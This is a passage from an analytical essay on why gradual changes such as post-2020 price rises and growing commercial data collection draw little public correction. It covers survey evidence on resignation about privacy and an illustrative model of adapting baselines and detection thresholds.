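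If this is right, the baseline is closer to the price people expected than to the price they used to pay. At the end of 2023, the basket would have seemed $18 too expensive to someone who still compared it with the 2020 price, and $12 too expensive to someone who had expected 2% inflation. Such a baseline might also resolve the Reagan puzzle, because voters in 1984 had come to expect much faster price rises than they got. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of expectations as reference points would predict this kind of baseline.

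### Pay, mortgages, party and news

Prices may have seemed too high because people were poorer. In the official figures Stantcheva cites, the median full-time worker's real earnings fell 3.7% during 2021, hardly changed in 2022 and rose 2.2% in 2023. They ended 2023 about 1.3% lower than at the end of 2020, but 2.5% higher than at the end of 2019. The 2020 figure is artificially high because many low-paid workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of the calculation. So the typical worker's pay had roughly kept up with prices, but had not made the gains that three ordinary years would have brought.

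Lagging pay is a better explanation when wages are compared with the prices of particular goods. Bernstein and Posthumus found that wages rose much faster than grocery prices before the pandemic but only slightly faster afterwards, while electricity prices went from rising much more slowly than wages to rising faster. Lagging pay explains less about the two years before April 2026, because real wages rose for much of that time while sentiment fell. By November 2026 it had become a stronger explanation again, as wage growth slowed and purchasing power shrank, according to Marketplace's *As inflation accelerates, consumers show signs of restraint* (2026). Consumers as a whole could evidently still buy things. Real consumer spending grew at an annualised rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, according to a figure from The Economist quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Spend as if They Aren’t Anxious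 About Costs* (2026), though spending by rich households may mask the difficulties of others in that total.

A stronger rival explanation is that the official index left out borrowing costs. Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues argue in *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living* that these costs explain much of the low sentiment. Mortgage rates rose from under 3% in 2021 to over 7%. At 3%, first-year interest on a $300,000 loan is $9,000. If the same house then costs 40% more and the rate is 7%, the interest is over $29,000. This is consistent with the research finding, quoted in Fortune (2024), that interest payments on a new mortgage for the average house more than tripled. Mason notes in *At Barron’s* that inflation would have peaked at 18% in 2022 if interest had been included.

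The United States removed borrowing costs from the consumer price index in 1983, as Econlib's *Should inflation measures include borrowing costs* explains. This may be why the standard model worked for 1979–80, when the index still included them. Borrowing costs could also help explain the Reagan puzzle, since mortgage rates fell during Reagan's first term and rose under Biden. The evidence extends beyond this American episode. According to AIER, a free-market research institute, the researchers found that interest rates help explain sentiment in ten countries.

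But most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so those who had borrowed before 2022 kept their low payments when interest rates rose. Krugman accepts that higher rates matter but doubts they can explain a mood worse than during the stagflation of the 1970s. The price level and borrowing costs may both have contributed. The models of Bernstein, Posthumus and Morris don't include interest rates, so some of the effect they attribute to the price level may come from expensive loans.

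Partisanship explains less, though it does affect people's answers. Stantcheva found that Republicans blamed the Biden administration for inflation, while Democrats blamed greed. Econbrowser shows that after the 2026 midterms, Republicans' economic expectations moved in the opposite direction from everyone else's. But complaints about prices continued after a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House. Between January and September 2026, sentiment fell by 20% among Republicans and 13% among Democrats, which is hard to explain by party loyalty.

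News coverage also seems to play a limited part. Morris found that its tone explained about 14% of the variation in how many people blamed prices, and that the unexplained variation still strongly predicted sentiment. In an October 2025 poll of 1,567 people, 41% of those who followed political news least named prices as the country's most important problem, compared with 25% of those who followed it most. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who follow political news closely have more problems to choose from and may name another one even if they resent high prices just as much.

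### How long the resentment might last

In *It'll be years before Americans get used to higher prices*, Morris and Nir (2026) calculated that prices in the spring of 2026 were about 15% higher than people expected. They forecast that this gap would close in April 2029 if inflation immediately fell to 2% and stayed there. At 3% inflation it would close in November 2029, and at 3.5% in April 2030.

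These dates depend heavily on how Morris and Nir define an expected price. Their model fits a trend to prices from fifteen to five years earlier and extends it to the present. A jump in prices therefore doesn't affect the baseline for five years, and then gradually becomes part of it. The rule is plausible, but they assumed this timetable rather than measuring how long shoppers take to adjust. A rule that gave more weight to recent prices would produce earlier dates.

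Other research makes a lag of several years at least plausible. The economist Stefan Nagel concluded from 57 years of Michigan data that people's long-run inflation expectations change only slowly, and in response to the inflation they see rather than to what central banks say (Chicago Booth, *To Tame Inflation, Talk Isn’t Enough*). Sudden losses of income can also depress sentiment for a while. Bastian and Harvey (2026) found in *When Policy Shapes Perception* that when Congress let an enlarged child tax credit lapse, each $1,000 that families lost lowered sentiment by 1.7 points, with an effect still present two years later. The lost income is also another rival explanation for low sentiment, because families lost it just as prices were rising.

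### The same rise at two speeds

At 2% a year, prices rise by 22% in ten years. From the end of 2020, they rose by that much in just over four years, with 18% coming in the first three. If people permanently judged prices against an old one, the slow rise should eventually have caused as much resentment as the fast one. It apparently did not, since prices doubled between 1990 and 2019 while sentiment stayed close to what ordinary economic conditions predicted. A model fitted to those years could miss a constant level of resentment about prices, but if resentment had grown as prices rose, the model's error should have grown too.

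A slow-moving baseline could produce this contrast. If people judged prices against those of five years earlier, they would have found them about 10% too high during a decade of 2% inflation and about 22% too high at the end of 2023. Perhaps people put up with 10% and object to 22%, in which case a detection threshold lies between the two. Or perhaps they allow for ordinary inflation in advance and notice only the excess.

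Evidence from the 1970s favours the second possibility. At the end of 1979, prices were nearly 50% higher than five years before, yet Bernstein and Posthumus found no more gloom than the usual variables predicted. This evidence is weak, because inflation that year was high enough to explain the bad mood by itself. If the finding holds, there is no single rate of change above which people object. The limit would depend on the rate they were used to, so people in a country used to 6% inflation would not object to 6%.

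The two rises differed in more than speed. Before the pandemic, pay rose comfortably faster than food prices, and people could predict 2% inflation. After 2020, pay struggled to keep up, and the jump in prices surprised most people. To isolate the effect of speed, economists would have to hold both pay growth relative to prices and predictability constant, which nobody has managed. But both differences are partly results of speed. Many employers review pay once a year, so wages can match a 2% rise far more easily than a 7% one, and a slow, steady trend is easier to predict.

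Voters punished the Democrats over prices in 2024, and in the 2026 midterms almost 90% called affordability a crucial or major issue. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, largely because of the cost of living, according to *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026). But politicians have no good way to restore the old prices. Economists warn that lowering the overall price level would probably take a deep recession, and Bernstein and Posthumus recommend making particular things like housing and childcare more affordable instead. So for most goods, voters' resentment can fade only as incomes rise or people's baseline adjusts to the new prices.

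### What could keep an old price in mind

People may find an old price unusually easy to keep as a baseline because it is an exact number, they see the new price every week, and they pay the difference themselves. Research supports some of this. When Stantcheva asked what most influenced people's views of future inflation, 65% chose recent price changes in their own purchases and only 13% chose news reports. 59% thought food prices had risen the most. The anger people reported feeling in shops suggests they experience a higher price as a personal loss, and people usually feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

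There is less evidence that people remember exact prices. The Mannheim students who gave so much weight to a share's first price could see it on a screen, whereas shoppers rarely have a record of what they paid in 2020. Shoppers' overestimates of inflation suggest a vague sense that things used to be much cheaper. Frequent purchases may help people forget old prices, because each visit to the shop lets them get used to the new ones. Customers in Xu's vending machine experiment returned within months of a price increase.

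Rising inequality has none of these features. Few people could say what share of income the top 1% received in 2020, and nobody pays more at a till when that share rises. The public's reaction to prices is thus a poor guide to how it would respond if inequality rose just as fast.

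## Commercial data collection and the sense that nothing can be done

Shoppers rarely see what a shop learns about them. Retailers record purchases, track customers' phones in the store, and buy further details from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) cites an estimate that by 2014 one broker, Acxiom, held about 1,500 pieces of information on each of more than 500 million internet users. This case differs from income inequality because most Americans tell pollsters that they object to such practices. Their objections have seldom stopped data collection from growing.

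### Early protests and what became of them

Some early protests won concessions. In 2000, after an outcry and a federal investigation, DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across websites, dropped a plan to link their browsing to their names. In 2016 Google, which had since bought DoubleClick, changed its privacy policy to allow the same kind of linking, and there was little protest.

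Facebook faced a bigger revolt in September 2006, when it introduced News Feed, a page that automatically showed users what their friends had been doing on the site. Time reported that more than 745,000 people joined a group opposing it within about 72 hours. About 10% of users threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site, according to an employee quoted in Fortune (2016). Security expert Bruce Schneier's *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* (2006) described Facebook's founder as "completely stunned".

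Facebook apologised and let users keep some information out of the feed. The protest's organisers said this dealt with most of their basic complaints (International Business Times). But users could not turn the feed off (Privacy International, *Facebook introduces News Feed*), and ten years later it was the main way people used the site (Fortune).

News Feed was a digest of information "that had been available all along", as Teller, a reporter for the Harvard Crimson, put it. Users seem to have reacted to suddenly seeing how exposed they were, which fits the idea of a detection threshold. They were also objecting to what their friends could see, which is a separate issue from what Facebook itself could see.

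In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. People protested again, and Facebook closed it two years later while settling a lawsuit. In each of these protests, people had a launch to react to and a company to blame. Much of the later growth in data collection came through small additions that few people would notice, such as another tracker on a web page or another sensor in a shop.

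### Wanting control without expecting it

People who say they value privacy often hand over their data anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Marketers say customers decide that a discount or a free service is worth the information. Turow, Hennessy and Draper suspected that many people had given up on controlling their data.

In early 2015, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 1,506 American internet users. They mixed two statements about control in with others. Eighty-four percent of people agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had "come to accept" having little control over it. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

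Only 4% of respondents agreed with all three statements that described the trade as acceptable, yet 43% said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. That share fell to about 20% when interviewers said the supermarket would use the records to work out things like shoppers' income or ethnic background.

Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up data are more likely to be resigned than to think they are getting a fair deal. They point out that 57% of those who accepted the discount were resigned. But 58% of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more likely than others to accept it. People who approved of such trades were more likely to accept (a correlation of 0.56). Resignation may still explain why people put up with a system they dislike.

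The survey also included 13 true-or-false questions about marketing practices and the law. Most people did badly, and 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. Those who knew more were more likely to be resigned. If misperception were the main obstacle to public correction, better-informed people should have been more likely to push back. But better-educated people were also more resigned and may differ in other ways, so the result does not show that learning the facts makes people give up.

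Pew Research Center's *A deep dive into online privacy choices* (2023) reports that the most knowledgeable Americans were more sceptical that their actions would make a difference, but were also more likely to take precautions, such as refusing cookies or using a private browser.

Turow repeated the two resignation questions in 2022 with a different team. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies’ Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 74% of 2,014 people were resigned. Turow sees a large increase, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. But most people answered the second survey online instead of by phone, and its wording had changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe". Someone furious about having no control could agree with the new wording and reject the old one.

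In Pew's figures, by contrast, the share of Americans who felt they had little or no control over the data companies collect fell from 81% in 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Americans to Companies*) to 73% in 2023. Ipsos' *Everyone is concerned about data privacy* also gives 73%. Resignation is common, but it may not be growing.

### Whether companies encourage people to give up

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information digital companies hold about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

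*The Tradeoff Fallacy* cites a 2012 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person comes across online would take 25 days a year. Some lawyers who write these policies admitted to Turow that they do not design them for ordinary people to understand. Companies also often deliberately make refusing collection confusing and inconvenient, according to Route Fifty's *Why people don’t demand data privacy* (2025). A customer who tries twice to opt out and fails may reasonably decide not to try again.

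Companies benefit when people give up on refusing data collection, but that alone does not prove that companies intend it. A lawyer might write an unreadable policy simply to protect the company from being sued. The effect on customers is much the same either way. Researchers can test whether people give up because refusing is difficult. If so, many should refuse as soon as it becomes easy.

In *Privacy cynicism* (2016), Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini proposed that term for a related attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation toward companies' handling of personal data. The attitude helps people cope, because someone who has decided that protection is pointless can keep using a service without constant worry. Their later paper, *Inequalities in privacy cynicism* (2024), warns of a possible vicious cycle of disempowerment, in which people who stop protecting themselves give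 away more data and then have even less control.

The cycle is not complete. According to a summary by Grant (2021), the three researchers found in a survey that German internet users did not regard protection as entirely futile. In the 2022 American survey, 46% agreed that trying to protect their data made no difference, far fewer than the 74% counted as resigned. The resigned group therefore includes many people who still think protection is worth trying.

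### Have people stopped minding?

Another explanation is that people's idea of normal privacy has changed. Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply Pauly's fisheries argument to privacy in *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024). When Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, some people in security said it was unfair to call the company's monitoring "spying", because everyone expects cloud providers to watch their users. Schneier and Raghavan reply that everyone expects it only because the baseline has moved. Software once ran on computers that their owners controlled, and now most of it sends data back to its maker. Each generation sees the privacy of its youth as normal, and security professionals judge by what was common when they started work.

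A shifted baseline could also reduce people's legal right to privacy, because the American Supreme Court has long tied that right to whether a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to set limits based on what a healthy system would look like, as fisheries regulators do with catches, rather than on how this decade compares with the last.

Their essay offers no survey evidence, and it is mainly about what people expect. People can expect to be watched and still hate it. The stronger claim, that they have stopped minding, makes different predictions from resignation:

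| | People have stopped minding | People mind but expect no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys over time | Fewer people object | Objections stay common, along with doubts that anything will help |
| Age | People who grew up with data collection object less | Little difference |
| When refusing becomes easy | Few people bother | Many people refuse |

The 2015 and 2022 surveys asked several similar questions, which allows a rough check of the first prediction:

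| Share of American internet users who | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject secret data collection in exchange for a discount | 91% | 88% |
| Reject a shop monitoring what they do on its Wi-Fi | 71% | 68% |
| Reject a shop building a picture of them to improve its service | 55% | 61% |
| Want control over what marketers learn about them | 84% | 91% |
| Would give their supermarket data for discounts | 43% | 47% |

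Objections hardly changed over seven years in which companies learned to track people across more devices. The share of Americans concerned about how companies use their data was also steady, at 79% in Pew Research Center (2019) and 81% in the center's 2023 survey. In 2023, 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference, and only 29% said privacy was not that big a deal to them. The share who said they understood little or nothing of what companies did with their data rose from 59% to 67% between the two surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% of Americans thought that greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure.

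The evidence on age is mixed. In 2015, resignation did not differ significantly between age groups. But Pew found that 41% of adults under 50 thought it unacceptable for social media companies to analyse what people do on their sites to personalise content, compared with 56% of those 50 and over. That fits a baseline shifting between generations. Younger people were less accepting of police surveillance, however. 57% of people under 30 thought it acceptable for police to obtain footage from home security cameras during an investigation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Young people therefore don't seem to have lower standards of privacy in general. They may be more tolerant of personalised content because they get more out of it.

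Turow and colleagues expect resignation to turn into acceptance eventually. They think that the more people accept that companies will take their data, the more normal it will seem, and that a generation from now people will not complain when police and governments use the same techniques. Seven years is too short to rule that out. If that happened, the problem would no longer be that people fail to act on their preferences but that their preferences have changed, and making refusal easier would then do little good.

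### What people do when refusing takes one tap

Apple provided a large test of the third prediction in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, owners who wanted to limit tracking had to find a switch in the settings, and most had not changed it.

Once the question appeared on the screen, most people said no. Analytics firms' estimates of the share who agreed range from under a fifth to nearly half, depending on which apps and users they count. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales in 2022. People who had stopped minding data collection would have had little reason to refuse, so the result supports the view that people were resigned to it, or at least suggests that the effort of refusing had stopped many of them from doing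 so earlier.

The response to Apple's prompt does not show how much people care about privacy. The prompt used the word "track", which sounds unpleasant, and Apple's rules barred apps from penalizing people who refused. When refusing costs money, as in the supermarket question, nearly half of Americans say they would hand over data. Apparently, many people who would tap a button for privacy would not give up a discount for it.

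### Privacy law as a late correction

Apple's prompt was a decision by one company, which also sells advertising. Governments have acted too, drawing on a standard older than the commercial internet. In 1973 an American government committee worried about computerised records drew up principles that included telling people about data collection, getting their consent and letting them correct mistakes. Several American states have since written versions of these principles into law, as Turow and colleagues explain, and Europe has adopted similar but broader ones. By 2026 about twenty states had general privacy laws.

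Experts and scandals created much of the early pressure for regulation. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2012, and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance increased support for it the following year. The regulation took effect in 2018.

In California, the public played a larger part. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, paid for a petition to put a privacy law to a popular vote, and more than 600,000 people signed. Legislators passed their own law in June 2018 in return for the petition's withdrawal, three months after the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2020, 56% of California's voters approved a stronger version. The demand had probably existed for years, but people could do little about it until Mactaggart funded the petition.

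National politicians have been slower. In the 2022 survey, 79% of Americans said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. A year later, the United States still had no comprehensive national privacy law. Calling something urgent in a survey takes no effort, and members of Congress may have judged that few voters would punish them for waiting.

Enforcement has become more serious. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2024 the New York Times revealed that General Motors had been sharing records of people's driving that ended up with insurers. Many drivers had not known about the sharing, so they could hardly have objected sooner. The company stopped, and in January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission completed an order barring it for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting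 agencies. The same month, California opened a service that lets residents make a single request for every registered data broker to delete their information.

These measures have made some practices harder, but most privacy laws still allow collection if people are notified and can refuse. Companies can therefore obey the law and collect more every year. Turow and colleagues argue that genuine consent is impossible at this scale because people neither understand the practices nor believe they can control them. In their 2022 survey, 77% answered no more than nine of 17 basic questions correctly. Pew found that 45% of Americans were both concerned about companies' use of their data and frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them.

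In 2023, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation, about as many as in 2019, although several states had passed privacy laws in between. The thermostat model would predict a fall in demand if those laws had given people what they wanted. Data collection may have grown as fast as the rules. People may also not have noticed the rules, since the share who said they understood little or nothing about privacy law rose from 63% to 72% over the same four years.

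## How slow a change must be to escape correction

The trends described so far differ in too many ways to show the effect of slowness alone. The small mathematical model below varies only the speed of change and holds everything else constant. Its numbers are invented for illustration, not fitted to opinion data. It mainly shows what must be true for a slow trend to continue indefinitely without provoking a complaint.

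### A baseline that trails a rising level

Take the invented policy again. It starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people go on wanting 40 throughout, so if they fail to object, the reason is their baseline and not their preference. The actual level, P, rises by v points a year. The baseline, B, also starts at 40 and follows P at a speed that depends on how far behind it is:

dB/dt = (P − B)/τ

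The left-hand side is how fast the baseline moves. If the adaptation time, τ, is five years, the baseline rises by 1 point a year when the gap is 5 points and by 2 points a year when it is 10.

The trend widens the gap by v points a year while adaptation narrows it by gap/τ. At first the baseline hardly moves, so the gap grows almost as fast as the policy. As the gap grows, the baseline speeds up, until it is rising as fast as P and the gap stops growing. Solving the equation gives the gap after t years:

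P − B = vτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here e is about 2.718, and the part in brackets rises from 0 toward 1, so the gap approaches vτ but never reaches it, however long the trend lasts. People complain once the gap reaches the detection threshold, θ. If vτ is no larger than θ, they never complain, so the critical rate is θ/τ. With a threshold of 10 points and an adaptation time of five years, the critical rate is 2 points a year.

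| Rise per year | Ceiling on the gap | First complaint | Total rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 7.5 points | Never | – |
| 2.1 points | 10.5 points | After 15.2 years | 32 points |
| 3 points | 15 points | After 5.5 years | 16.5 points |
| 10 points | 50 points | After 1.1 years | 11 points |

At 1.5 points a year, the policy climbs 60 points in 40 years and reaches the top of the scale. By then people regard 92.5 as normal. They would still choose 40, but nothing has prompted them to say so.

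Complaints can also slow a change without reversing it. Suppose the government pauses the 3-point trend when people object and resumes it when they stop. The baseline rises during each pause and the complaints die down, so the policy still rises by about 2 points a year. To get back to 40, the government has to lower the level while people are still annoyed.

Different ways of updating a baseline can give the same critical rate. Moore and colleagues estimated that Americans judge temperatures against a weighted average of the weather two to eight years earlier. With any average of that kind, a steady trend eventually leaves a gap equal to v times the average age of the years included. If all seven years counted equally, their average age would be five and the critical rate would again be 2 points a year. The gap would stop growing after eight years instead of levelling off gradually.

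### When people remember where the trend began

The word "never" in the table depends on people completely forgetting the starting point. If the baseline stays at 40, the gap after t years is v times t, and any steady rise reaches the threshold after θ/v years. People then object at the same level, 50, whatever the speed. A rise of 1.5 points a year reaches that level in under seven years, while a rise of 0.1 points a year takes a century.

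Coggins and colleagues build a version of the thermostat model in which voters have fixed preferences and there are two parties, one of which would set policy at 30 and the other at 70. If policy jumps each time power changes hands, so does the share of voters who want more government. If policy moves gradually toward the governing party's position, opinion still turns against it, but later and more smoothly. In their model, gradual change delays the correction but does not prevent it, because the voters' point of comparison never moves.

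People may well fall between these extremes. Suppose they give a weight of 0.2 to the original level and 0.8 to the moving baseline. The gap they feel is then:

0.2vt + 0.8vτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The first term keeps growing, although the second still has a ceiling. At 1.5 points a year, the total reaches 10 after about 14.5 years, when the policy has risen by about 22 points. So a trend that would never have triggered correction under complete adaptation now does, but only after roughly twice the rise that would have alarmed someone with a perfect memory.

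Partial memory also limits how far any trend can go. Once the policy has risen by 50 points, the first term alone reaches 10, so even the slowest rise must provoke a complaint by then. If people gave half the weight to the starting point, as the students in Mannheim did with share prices, the limit would be 20 points. But with a weight of 0.2, a trend of half a point a year would provoke a complaint only after 80 years, when few of the people complaining would remember the starting point.

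People might instead adapt to the trend itself, as they may do with inflation. Any steady trend could then become acceptable, and only an acceleration would draw complaints. This is worse for public correction than the basic model, because steady change has no critical rate.

### Lifelong baselines and new generations

Pauly's account of fisheries research suggests another rule, in which people never adapt but each generation starts from a different level. Suppose everyone takes the level at the start of adult life as normal and keeps that baseline until death. If people set their baselines 25 years ago on average, the average gap under a long-running trend is 25v, which stays below 10 points as long as the policy rises by less than 0.4 points a year. This critical rate is a fifth of the rate for an adaptation time of five years, because people keep their baselines much longer.

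Old and young people disagree about how much has changed, which the average doesn't show. Suppose adults' baselines are spread evenly over the past 50 years. At 0.3 points a year, the average gap is 7.5 points, but anyone whose baseline is more than 33 years old sees a gap of over 10. The oldest third of adults therefore have grounds to complain at any given time, but the people who replace them measure the change from a different, higher baseline.

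A critical rate based on the average would miss this permanent minority. For no one to object, the trend could rise no faster than 0.2 points a year, so a 10-point rise would take at least 50 years. Whether a third of the public can force a correction depends on politics. Older people vote in large numbers in many countries, but younger people can easily dismiss them as nostalgic, and without records it would be hard to prove either side wrong.

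### Uneven steps, bad years and sensitive people

Real policies seldom change smoothly. If the 1.5-point trend came as a 7.5-point increase every five years, the first step would pass without complaint. The second would come before people had fully adjusted to the first, and the gap would reach 10.3 points, enough to prompt correction. Steps of 4.5 points every three years would narrowly escape correction, with the gap peaking at 9.97 points.

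A government cannot exceed the critical rate in the long run by varying the timing of its changes. The baseline rises at a speed of gap/τ, so if the gap always stays below 10, the baseline rises by less than 2 points a year. Over many years the policy can rise only as fast as the baseline, so its average speed must also be below 2 points a year. The fastest way to change the policy without drawing complaints is to begin with a jump of just under 10 points and then climb steadily at just under 2 points a year.

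Random variation turns the critical rate into a range of speeds over which complaints grow steadily rarer as the change slows. Suppose that events push the level above or below its trend for a year at a time, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that their effect on the baseline is small enough to ignore. Under the 1.5-point trend, the gap has settled at 7.5 points, so a year at least 2.5 points above trend provokes a complaint, which happens about one year in nine. At 1 point a year, the gap settles at 5 points, and a complaint requires a year at least 5 points above trend, which happens only about once in 160 years.

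This assumes that the threshold stays at 10, but people who live with a variable level might learn to ignore bigger departures from normal, as they do with the weather. A bad year followed by a better one may not prompt them to correct the trend.

People also differ in how much change they will tolerate. If individual thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 3, a steady gap of 7.5 points bothers about 20% of the public, and a gap of 5 points bothers about 5%. Similarly, Wlezien points out that survey respondents who say spending is "about right" range from those close to wanting less to those close to wanting more.

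The political scientist James Stimson, in *Opinion Flows*, gives a reason to think a sensitive minority could be enough to prompt correction. Most Americans ignore politics most of the time, and many of their answers to pollsters are close to random. Random answers cancel out in a large sample, so the average moves with the few who are paying attention. People who don't follow a subject also borrow the opinion of someone they trust who does. On this view, the public's effective threshold for noticing change is closer to that of its most alert members than to the typical voter's.

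But the argument works only if people's errors are independent. If everyone's baseline has drifted up together, their answers are all wrong in the same direction, and averaging preserves the mistake. Stimson says that aggregation in general strengthens whatever is regular in people's responses, whether or not it is correct. The attentive minority helps only if it has adapted less than everybody else. That is plausible for people who work with old records, as the reserve managers' knowledge of past bird numbers suggested, but following the news every day could just as easily make someone adapt faster.

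### Nerves that fail to fire

Nerves behave in much this way. A nerve fires when an electric current raises the voltage across its membrane to a certain threshold. If the current grows too slowly, the nerve may not fire at all, even when the current reaches a strength that would have triggered it if switched on suddenly.

In 1936 the British physiologist A. V. Hill described this effect, known as accommodation, with a pair of equations. One describes the excitation that the current produces, and the other describes how the threshold rises as excitation continues. The excitation passes the threshold only if the current grows fast enough to outpace that rise. Later research traced the effect to channels in the membrane. When the voltage rises slowly, the sodium channels that produce the impulse have time to shut down, and the potassium channels that oppose it have time to open.

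In the model of public complaint, the level that would provoke an objection is B + θ, which rises in the same way as the nerve's threshold. Some nerve cells accommodate very little and fire even when the current rises slowly, which parallels partial memory in the model. A critical rate therefore exists in at least one well-studied system, but that system is a single cell that operates over thousandths of a second and has no record of earlier currents.

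The same mathematics can also make slow change look like the safer choice. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) models ecological and social systems that adapt while their environment steadily changes, and has an almost identical expression for the lag. In that model, a system that can't keep up collapses into a degraded state because of the speed of the change rather than the conditions it has reached. As the speed approaches the limit, the system can recover from fewer setbacks, much as a smaller surprise can provoke a complaint when the gap is already close to the threshold.

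Adaptation helps people live with changes they cannot prevent. Someone who never got used to growing old, for example, would have a miserable life. Adaptation becomes a problem for public correction when people could have stopped the change and would have wanted to.

### Pressure that builds up instead of leaking away

Two older ideas in political science lead to a different expectation about slow trends. In a 1991 book, Stimson proposed that the public tolerates a range of policies. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Stimson*, politicians who go too far outside this "zone of acquiescence" provoke a backlash, so conservative policies create demand for liberal ones and vice versa.

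The zone resembles a detection threshold on either side of normal. If its edges depend on what people want, a slow trend triggers the backlash at the same level as a fast one but takes longer to get there. If its edges move with current policy, the zone behaves like the adapting baseline, and a slow enough trend never leaves it.

Opinion in the 1980s is some evidence that the range of policies the public accepts does not simply follow policy. Stimson reports that in 1980, 48% of Americans said the country spent too little on the environment and 17% said too much. By the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the figures were 65% and 5%. The movement was gradual, and most of the spending cuts of those years reduced planned growth rather than dollars spent. *The Moving Centre* (Bartle, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Stimson, 2010) found that Britain's political centre also shifted in response to government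 activity between 1950 and 2005. But Americans may have been reacting to Reagan's party rather than to accumulated small changes. Stimson thinks most people are comfortable ignoring politics as long as politicians keep to small changes, and fear of a huge reaction stops politicians from attempting radical ones.

The second idea, policy friction, concerns the government's side of the thermostat. Laws are hard to pass even when many people want them, so policy stays almost still for years and then changes abruptly. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, compare this to the plates of the earth's crust, which friction holds in place until enough pressure builds for them to slip suddenly.

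The main example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress expanded the programme in 1939, then made only two very minor adjustments in the next eleven years. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. The reform that finally passed in 1950 raised benefits by 77%. Real spending on the programme, which had grown by 3% the year before, grew by 25% and then by 37%.

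Jones and colleagues found the same mixture of long stability and occasional large jumps in all 15 data sets they examined, including federal budgets, elections and share prices. The jumps were more pronounced in institutions where reaching a decision was harder. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, report that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A parliament can discuss a grievance much more easily than it can pass a law about it.

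If friction alone operated, pressure against a slow trend would accumulate until it produced a late, large correction. In the baseline model, pressure decays at a rate set by τ, so a slow trend never builds up enough to trigger one. Jones and colleagues' evidence can't show which account fits public opinion, because it measures what institutions do, not what people consider normal. The Social Security case suggests how pressure can survive a long wait. Presidents, commissions and committees kept returning to the issue, so reform did not depend on the public staying annoyed for eleven years.

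Slow institutions may be more likely to correct a persistent, moderately fast trend than a single sudden change, because people can adapt to the sudden change before the institution acts. Suppose a policy jumps by 20 points overnight and then stays put. With the same threshold and adaptation time as before, the gap falls below 10 after three and a half years and the complaints stop, too soon for a legislature that needs a decade to act. The 3-point trend keeps the gap above the threshold for as long as it continues, so the complaints last long enough for even a slow legislature to respond.

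Complaints may also spread by imitation. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated* distinguishes friction from cascading, in which people and organisations copy those that have already acted, so the response suddenly grows. A trend that bothers 20% of the public could go unopposed for years and then meet a wave of objections because a few prominent people spoke up, and no simple critical rate of change would predict when.

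### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

The easiest quantity in the model to find is v, because statistical offices publish many of the levels that people might object to. The adaptation time, τ, is far less certain. The figure of five years comes from Moore and colleagues' study of how often Americans mention the weather, but it describes how long unusual cold takes to become unremarkable, which depends on the threshold as well as τ. If people ignore differences of less than 0.5°C, and a week 3°C colder than before stops being remarkable after five years, then τ is only about 2.8 years. With a threshold of 10 points, that would raise the critical rate in the invented example from 2 points a year to about 3.6.

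We have little reason to expect the same figure for other subjects. If people adapt faster to things they encounter more often, their baselines for remote subjects such as the police budget should move more slowly than their baselines for the weather, which would lengthen τ and lower the critical rate. For some subjects, people may have no baseline at all, and their silence would then be due to misperception.

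Almost nothing is known about θ in politics. The slow and fast rises in American prices are consistent with a critical inflation rate between 2% and a little over 4% a year, but only if shoppers compare prices with those of five years before. There is not even a rough estimate for income inequality. If people object only when the top 1%'s share of income before taxes and benefits changes by at least 10 points, even those who remembered 1979 perfectly would not have objected to the 9-point rise from 1979 to 2022, and the slowness of the rise would not explain the lack of complaint.

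If the threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 20 points and the adaptation time from 2.5 to 10 years, the critical rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 points a year. That range includes most trends anyone would call gradual, so we cannot currently use the model to classify a particular political trend as too slow to correct.

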